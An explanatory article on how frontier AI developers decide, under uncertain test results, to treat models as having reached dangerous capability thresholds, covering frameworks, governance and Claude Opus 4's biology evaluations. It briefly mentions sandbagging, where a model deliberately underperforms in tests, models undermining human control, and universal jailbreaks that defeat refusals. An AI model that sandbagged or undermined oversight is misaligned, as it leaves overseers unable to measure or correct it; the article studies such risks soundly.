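# Precautionary safety designations at frontier AI developers

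## What a precautionary designation is

A precautionary designation is a developer's decision to treat an AI model as if it had reached a dangerous level of capability when the evidence does not settle whether it has. OpenAI made one on February 5, 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold" in cybersecurity, but was "taking a precautionary approach" because it could not "rule out the possibility" that the model had reached it.

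The High threshold is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's rules, below Critical. For cybersecurity, High describes a model that removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. "Definitive evidence" in that statement would amount to a rule-in, which shows that the model has that ability. To "rule out" the threshold is to show that the model falls below it. OpenAI could do neither for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it took the precautionary approach and switched on the protections for a High model anyway. Rule-outs can be routine. In the same document, OpenAI ruled out the High level for AI self-improvement, which it equates with the work of a capable mid-career research engineer.

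### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

OpenAI's rules are an example of a safety framework, a policy that a developer writes and publishes for itself and that ties levels of dangerous capability to required protections. Each level is a capability threshold, which describes something a model could do, or help a person do, that would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most thresholds are set in words rather than numbers. For example, OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known threat, and OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful".

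The safeguards cover misuse by people, harmful action by the model itself, and theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run it without the developer's controls. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its safeguards in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Separate AI models read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. To guard against theft, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the weights take up so much space.

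A developer reports on all this in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, system cards include safety evaluations, performance limits, risks to society and the results of adversarial testing.

These practices date from 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models (the most capable ones of their day), introduced the idea of a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) dates the first pilot to September of that year, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which had four risk levels and thresholds that the company called "speculative". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly committed to such policies. According to *A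 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and the other thirteen promised to publish by February 2025. By December 2025 METR counted twelve frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) classes these documents as "voluntary self-governance" and argues that the second version of OpenAI's framework does not bind the company to mitigate any risk.

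### Why tests leave the question open

A developer cannot directly test whether a model would enable serious harm, for example by giving it to a novice and seeing whether they produce a pathogen, or by letting it attack a working hospital network. Developers instead use proxies, which are safer tasks that draw on some of the same skills. Results on different proxies can conflict. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex and several earlier models written questions about faulty laboratory protocols, and all of them scored below the median of a group of PhD scientists. On questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, all of them beat the median expert. Neither score shows whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help.

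Some proxy tests can show that a model is below a capability level but not that it has reached it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used three tests and regarded success on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level, partly because its simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so it may have reached High or may only have been good at the tests.

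Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability so that a test does not understate it. Testers choose the strongest settings, use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and connect it to the best software tools they have. They also have to keep the model working. When GPT-5.3-Codex stopped before solving a challenge or responded with a request for hints, testers at the security company Irregular resumed the run. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because techniques keep improving after the test. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, and ruling out a capability always involves a guess about how much more ability someone else might draw out.

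The most direct evidence on misuse comes from measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful or proxy task with the model than without it. That takes a trial with two groups of people, and testing people is slow and expensive, so these trials tend to be small. Even measuring how well experts do unaided, which is simpler, has involved few people. OpenAI's expert baselines for two of its biology tests came from 19 and 12 scientists. With groups that small, a few unusually good or bad participants can change the result a lot, and the margin of error is wide.

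This would matter little for a model far below the threshold. But Anthropic observed in 2025 that a model's status takes longer to determine as models approach the threshold, so the doubt is greatest for the models where the answer matters.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at an uplift of 3, meaning that people with the model complete a proxy task three times as often as people without it. A trial finds an uplift of 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 4.5, which is roughly the range of true values that the result leaves plausible. The whole range lies above 1, so the model clearly helps, but the range also includes 3, so the true uplift could be above or below the threshold.

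The interval runs from 1.4 to 4.5, so the same data lead to different decisions depending on the burden of proof. If the developer must prove danger before it acts, it releases the model with ordinary protections, because the whole interval would have to lie above 3. If it must prove safety, the whole interval would have to lie below 3, so it applies the stronger safeguards.

A trial of this size would leave the question open for many models. Its margin of error is a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, so it could show that a model is below the threshold of 3 only if the estimate were under about 1.7, or above the threshold only if the estimate were over about 5.4. Adding participants would narrow this range slowly. If the estimate stayed at 2.5, the developer would need around ten times as many people to bring the top of the interval under 3. The burden of proof also affects whether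 a company that is eager to launch wants a bigger trial. A small, noisy trial will seldom prove anything, which suits the company if it must prove danger but costs it money if it must prove safety.

Instead of fixing a burden of proof, the developer could weigh the cost of being wrong. It can be wrong in two ways. It can release a model above the threshold without the safeguards (a missed danger), or put the safeguards on a model that did not need them (a false alarm). Assume that it had no view of the uplift before the trial, and that the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the true uplift exceeds 3 is then about 27%. Write M for the cost of a missed danger and F for the cost of a false alarm:

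- expected cost of ordinary protections: 0.27 × M
- expected cost of the stronger safeguards: 0.73 × F

The stronger safeguards are the better choice whenever M is more than about 2.7 times F. This condition is easy to meet, even though M is much smaller than the full damage of an epidemic because it accounts for the chance that nobody attempts an attack or that the attempt fails. Even at a 5% chance of being over the threshold, the safeguards would be the better choice if M were more than 19 times F.

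False alarms have drawbacks. Anthropic expects its filters to block some legitimate requests, and they add to its computing bill. In cybersecurity, safeguards also slow down defenders, who use attackers' techniques to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Unlike an attack, a false alarm can be reversed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections in May 2025, it wrote that it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

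The values of M and F in this sum are hard to find. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no developer had stated how much risk it would accept, and that each therefore set its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chose. They think regulators should, in principle, set the figure, as the US aviation authority does when it limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours.

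Developers write a burden of proof into their frameworks, some more plainly than others. Under Anthropic's policy at the time of Claude Opus 4, the higher standard applied both to a model over the threshold and to one that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it, which put the burden on proving safety. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists three possible results of a review: the model has crossed the threshold, it has not, or the reviewers need more research. The framework has no category for a model that might be on either side, although OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross". OpenAI took on a heavier burden than its framework spelled out when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out.

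OpenAI has since asked for proof about safeguards as well as capabilities. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each successive capability threshold.

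### Reached, treated as reached, or neither

These announcements are easy to misread. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the set of safeguards that Anthropic first switched on for Claude Opus 4. Strictly speaking, a model reaches a capability threshold, and Anthropic then applies ASL-3 to it. Saying that a model has reached ASL-3 confuses the threshold with the safeguards, which obscures whether Anthropic found that the model had crossed the threshold or applied the safeguards as a precaution.

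When a developer announces that a model has reached a threshold, it makes a claim about the model. OpenAI did so on September 1, 2026, for a model it called Astra. "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", the company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). In an earlier post, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule Critical out. Further evaluations led it to the firmer conclusion.

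A developer that makes a precautionary designation claims only that the evidence is inconclusive, and commits to acting as if the threshold has been reached. GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity and Claude Opus 4 are both examples. Users would not notice whether a designation is precautionary or confirmed, because the same filter blocks the same request either way. However, further testing can confirm or lift a precautionary designation, and these two designations should not be included in a count of models that have demonstrably reached a dangerous level.

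A developer can also add safeguards without making a designation. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High in cybersecurity, but the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* describes special training against harmful tasks, isolated environments for the model to work in, and configurable limits on its network access. OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". Until one did, or until OpenAI could no longer rule it out, these safeguards were ordinary product protections and did not have to meet the High standard for cybersecurity.

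## How the frameworks set their levels and who decides

A developer's obligations under a designation depend on the version of the framework in force at the time. OpenAI made its designations of 2025 and early 2026 under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on March 31, 2025, and version 2.2 on May 14. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was at version 2.0 from February until September, when version 3.0 replaced it.

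All three frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, the threats that METR found most often in developers' policies. The companies set their lowest biology thresholds at roughly similar points, but they differ on what to do when they cannot tell whether a model has reached one.

### Where the levels come from

The companies derive their thresholds from threat models, which describe who could cause a harm, how they would do it, and what obstacles they now face. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to enable someone to follow one of those paths.

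OpenAI first decides which risks to track. A risk qualifies only if the model could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools available in 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework on these grounds. It also moved nuclear weapons to a secondary list of research topics, because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

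The table uses version 3.0 for Google DeepMind. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Field | Developer and level | What the model can do | What the level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | High-standard security; High-standard misuse safeguards before external release |
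| Biology | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the making of a threat without human intervention | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
| Biology | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and deploy CBRN weapons | ASL-3 safeguards for deployment and security |
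| Biology | Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially advance the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 safeguards expected, contents still unwritten |
| Biology | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale | Safety case before external release; security level 2 |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | As for High in biology, plus High-standard safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
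| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Halt, as in biology |
| Cyber | Anthropic, no threshold | Not applicable | Continuing assessment |
| Cyber | Google DeepMind, cyber uplift 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Safety case before external release; security level 2 |
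| AI research | OpenAI, High | Match the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | High-standard security |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research, or make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt, as in biology |
| AI research | Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security; a written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
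| AI research | Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI | At least ASL-4 security; a similar written case expected |
| AI research | Google DeepMind, acceleration 1 | Has already sped up AI progress substantially over historical rates | Safety case before external or large-scale internal use; security level 3 |
| AI research | Google DeepMind, automation 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Safety case, as for acceleration 1; security level 4 |

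Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A safety case is an argument, open to assessment, that the developer has reduced a risk to an appropriate level. Google DeepMind (2025) said in September that it was extending its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models at an advanced AI-research CCL. Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from RAND, a US research institute, on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves.

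A false alarm is much more disruptive at Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels, than at High. At High, OpenAI has to filter requests and tighten security, and it may already have built much of what this requires. At Critical, it promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to revise the framework before a model reached Critical. A precautionary designation at Critical could therefore stop a whole project, and OpenAI faced that possibility with Astra in September 2026.

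Anthropic set no cyber threshold because it did not yet know where to put one. Defenders use the same abilities as attackers, so it thought evidence might eventually show that the higher safeguards were unnecessary. Its public CBRN-3 threshold is a summary. The company says it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and keeps a confidential list of the abilities that would lead it to act. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry body.

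The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's baseline is someone who has the online resources of 2023, funding and up to a year to spend, but no expertise at the start. Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline stops the measured uplift from shrinking just because older chatbots have become common. Otherwise each model would be compared only with the one before it, and small increases could add up to a large danger without any single model crossing a threshold. Anthropic concedes that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice.

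Numbers are most common in the AI-research thresholds. Anthropic estimated that the computing power behind the leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had multiplied its effect by 2.8, and that improvements after training had multiplied it by 3. Together, these amount to growth of about 35-fold a year. AI R&D-5 corresponds to two years of such growth in one, or 35 squared, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, and a cyber CCL required attackers' costs to fall by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0 has neither figure, so applying it depends more on judgement.

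### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, and to any system that substantially advances the frontier by acting on its own, even if only staff will use it. The framework also covers major changes to existing models, such as releasing their weights. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company, decides whether the framework applies.

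A covered model first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI can repeat as often as it updates its models. The biology tests, for example, cover sensitive information from five stages of an attack, from the idea to the release of the biological agent. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Since the tests are proxies, a score above the threshold is only a reason to examine the model further.

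Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report and note anything that affects how to interpret them, such as a fault in a test. SAG reviews the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive". A deep dive might involve human experts attacking the model, tests by outside evaluators, or a wet-lab study using real biological materials.

For a model over the threshold, SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could still happen, matches each with a protection, gives evidence of how well the protections work, and assesses the remaining risk. SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. OpenAI expects most launches to need few new safeguards, because those it built for earlier models carry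 over.

SAG's findings are recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

### When the tests do not settle the question

None of the three options available to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits a case where a deep dive leaves it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold only when the model stayed below the indicative scores. If a model exceeded those scores, the framework has no rule on how strong the evidence must be to conclude that it has not crossed the threshold.

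The framework still allows a precautionary designation. OpenAI introduces the three options with the words "These can include", so others are possible. It also bases each determination on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how robust the tests were. SAG can therefore recommend treating a doubtful model as High, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, but the framework does not require it to. Without that designation, the model could launch before its safeguards are finished, because OpenAI promises only to start work on them early.

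OpenAI comes closer to a precautionary rule in how it treats sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in tests than it could. One response it lists is to use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored. It does not treat ordinary uncertainty the same way.

Anthropic made the precautionary step compulsory. If the company cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, it said this might last for "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk, even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

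To avoid that outcome, Anthropic has to make a case with four parts. It must map the likely ways of causing harm and argue that it has missed no major one. Its tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker must fail to draw those skills out of a version of the model without safety training. Finally, Anthropic must informally forecast how much results will improve before the next full round of tests. Together, these must support the conclusion that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold unless widely available techniques for enhancing models improve surprisingly fast.

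If the case fails, Anthropic must apply ASL-3 and also confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. So doubt about CBRN-3 means Anthropic must gather evidence to rule out CBRN-4, a threshold for which it had not yet written any safeguards.

The rule has limits. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, judge whether the case is good enough, without a numerical definition of "sufficiently" or "unlikely". For AI research, Anthropic accepts an easier test, under which a model counts as below both thresholds if it cannot handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That test is useful only until models pass it. The rule also works only where there is a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had none for cyber, so it would not have required a designation like the one OpenAI made for GPT-5.3-Codex.

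### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind tries to deal with doubt by acting early, using an alert threshold in what it calls early warning evaluations. A model that reaches the threshold might reach the CCL before the company next assesses it. Version 1.0 of the framework, published in May 2024, already included this approach. At that time, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The threshold had to leave a safety buffer for the progress models made between tests.

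Suppose a CCL corresponds to a score of 80 on some test and models gain up to 15 points between rounds of testing. With an alert threshold of 65, a model will trigger an alert before it reaches 80. If progress speeds up to 25 points a round, a model could go from 60 to 85 without warning, so the company must lower the threshold to 55 or test more often. Google DeepMind's framework provides for both responses.

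Reaching an indicative threshold at OpenAI is a sign that the model may already have reached High. An alert at Google DeepMind means the company should assess more closely how far the model is from the CCL and prepare a response plan. Under version 2.0 of its framework, that plan could include putting deployment or further development on hold if the available safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 omits this sentence and instead lists conditions under which a model at a CCL poses an acceptable risk.

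The alert threshold gives Google DeepMind time to examine a model more closely, but the company has no fixed rule for a model that remains in doubt afterward. Version 3.0 allows further development and deployment if the risk assessment "indicates no CCL is reached", without stating how sure the assessors must be. The section on misalignment, which Google DeepMind describes as illustrative only, is stricter because it makes uncertainty part of the threshold's definition. A model reaches the first level once its reasoning is good enough that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

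The company can also change the threshold that triggers an alert. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, adds a lower tier of tracked levels and lets alert thresholds draw on expert assessments as well as test results. If a model triggers an alert but is still far from the critical capability level (CCL) and its risk is acceptable, the response plan may include updating the alert threshold. There is good reason to allow this, because alerts soon lose their value if harmless models trigger them. But the company that wants to launch the model also decides whether the threshold was too low.

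The invented trial in the previous section found an uplift of 2.5 against a threshold of 3, but values on both sides of the threshold remained plausible. With that result, Anthropic would have to apply the stronger safeguards. At OpenAI, SAG could order a larger trial or recommend treating the model as High. At Google DeepMind, the result would have triggered an alert threshold of 2, and the company would then have had to decide how close the model's true uplift was to 3.

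### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

A designation only protects people if the safeguards that follow are strong enough. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model, but it specifies neither an acceptable probability of harm nor a required degree of confidence. One reviewer could accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year and another only a 1 in 10,000 chance, and both could claim to be applying the standard. An appendix lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI warns against reading it as a definitive checklist. The vagueness of "sufficiently minimize" supports the complaint by Coggins and colleagues that the framework does not bind OpenAI to mitigate any risk.

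OpenAI sees the 2025 text as an improvement on this point. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing a risk means in practice. Staff must choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a level it must reach. They might measure how much effort testers need to get past the model's refusals, how many accounts a tester can open undetected, or how quickly engineers fix a known weakness. OpenAI had previously rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. So the framework calls for a target for each safeguard but has none for the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place.

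Developers justify using judgement rather than fixed scores by pointing to the weakness of the tests. OpenAI wants its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to consider how sound each test was. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or trigger stronger safeguards too soon, and that the science was too immature to say how large a buffer below a threshold should be. Google DeepMind expects "some level of subjective analysis" for the same reason.

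These are good reasons to use judgement in reading the evidence, but they do less to explain why a company leaves its goal unstated. OpenAI could state how much risk it will accept and still rely on SAG to judge whether a given model stays within that limit. The estimate would be rough, and a precise-looking target might give false comfort, but outsiders would at least know how much risk the company had accepted. Campos and colleagues found that no developer had disclosed this.

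### When a rival releases a risky model

Safeguards on one company's model do little if an attacker can use an equally capable model without them. OpenAI therefore reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

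The last conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but they only partly do so. OpenAI could weaken its protections until they were just better than those of its least careful competitor. If that competitor had almost none, OpenAI's could be very weak too. The condition on overall risk would then be the main limit, and OpenAI's own staff assess whether it is met.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI has not formally adjusted its requirements. When SAG considers whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it weighs, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless release elsewhere could therefore make safeguards for a new OpenAI model look sufficient when they otherwise would not. OpenAI promises to acknowledge publicly when it lowers its requirements, but it does not specifically promise to disclose how much a rival's model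 counted in an ordinary decision.

In 2025, Anthropic allowed itself a broader exception. It might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government for regulation. It did not promise to stay ahead of the rival. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

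Google DeepMind routinely considers rivals in its assessments. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company warned that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 lacks that warning, but a safety case can still take into account that a rival's public model has the same abilities and weaker protections, since another model with those abilities would then add little risk. The company may also reduce the recommended security for a similar reason.

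A precautionary designation is especially vulnerable to the argument that a similar model is already on sale without extra safeguards. A developer unsure whether its model has reached a threshold can conclude that even a correct designation would prevent little harm. That may be true for a single launch, but if every developer reasons this way, the first careless release sets the standard for all of them.

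### Who can overrule whom

The chief executive has authority over OpenAI's safety reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. Leadership can reject SAG's advice or decide without it, since SAG, as OpenAI puts it, has no power to "filibuster". Only the board ranks above the chief executive in this procedure. It can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

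Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model is far enough below a threshold and whether to deploy it. Before going ahead, they must share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy does not give the board or the Trust a veto over a particular launch. It also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two officials, although on any natural reading the chief executive must approve.

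Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to approve the safety case as adequate before a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) is released. The company does not name that function or explain who could overrule it. A governance section in version 3.1 describes legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but does not name a body either. An outsider can't tell from these two versions who at Google DeepMind would be accountable for a bad decision, though they can work this out for OpenAI and Anthropic.

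Anthropic made the firmest promise to tell a government. It would notify a US government body whenever a model needed more than ASL-2, its ordinary level of protection, which would include precautionary uses of ASL-3. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Under that wording, it would not have to report a model over the threshold if it believed its safeguards worked. OpenAI's framework includes no general duty to notify a government. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major launches, and its safeguards for models beyond High, though it may redact or summarise them.

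Staff can partly check these decisions. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation. Anthropic gives its staff summaries of its reports, lets them report breaches anonymously, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. It also committed to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it had followed its procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

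The companies that apply the rules can also change them. At OpenAI, SAG reviews a proposed change and leadership decides, under the same board oversight as for a launch. The leaders who must meet the requirements can therefore approve weaker ones. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text before it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. Google DeepMind leaves the review of changes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". It published version 3.1 in April 2026 without a press release, although it had issued one for each of the three previous versions, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

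Anthropic has changed its policy often, even with board approval. It lists four versions between February 24 and May 26, 2026, the first of which replaced much of the 2025 structure. Version 3.4 followed on July 8. The two versions of spring 2025 were six weeks apart. Version 2.1 added CBRN-4, split the AI-research threshold in two, and dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the current one.

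Version 2.2 narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, a category that includes any employee who has standing access to the systems that process a model's weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats a model's refusals, than through theft by one of a few employees. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

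## Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3, May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the safeguards that had covered every earlier Claude model, and the more capable Claude Opus 4, a larger model, under ASL-3. It called the use of ASL-3 a "precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model might turn out to need only ASL-2.

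Anthropic had judged its previous top model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, but had seen some improvement on proxy tasks for weapons work. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model stronger protections whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before it had to use them and to start finding their faults early.

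Anthropic chose to prepare early for ASL-3, but its policy required the ASL-3 protections once it could not rule out CBRN-3. The announcement understates this requirement by describing the whole decision as voluntary, saying that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution".

### What the biology tests found

Anthropic came closest to measuring the danger directly in a planning exercise. According to its *System Card* (2025) for the two models, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

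The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round. Every participant made critical errors.

Under Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would increase it significantly. Opus 4's uplift in the trial was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to that threshold to clear the model and concluded that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3".

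The margins of error support Anthropic's caution. The control group scored 25% ± 13% and the Opus 4 group scored 63% ± 13%. If the ± is the standard deviation of individual scores, then with nine people in each group the 95% interval for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a 95% margin on the averages, the interval is wider, roughly 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8.

The upper cutoff was practically out of reach. Because the control group scored 25%, even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative bar was a gain of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore show that a model was below the threshold or leave the question open, but it could hardly have shown that a model had crossed it.

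Anthropic ran several other tests for CBRN-3, and they pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
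| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | A fully viable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Laboratory skills, four tasks | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Not reached |

The long virology tasks gave Anthropic the most reason for concern. Claude worked as an agent to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen, and it had to get every subtask right. Anthropic treated scores between 50% and 80% as a reason for further evaluation. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored above the 80% rule-in threshold on one task and within the 50% to 80% range on the other.

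Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models about weapons scenarios. They wrote a report, without applying a pass mark, on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the path to a weapon, and some improvement in Sonnet 4 that they did not think would increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

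Some of the remaining tests provided little information. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology questions, so a pass by Opus 4 added nothing. Both new models did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons-knowledge questions, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examines whether Anthropic's tests supported the ASL-3 decision at all. Epoch AI found that models had gone from mostly below expert level on public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 to clearly above it.

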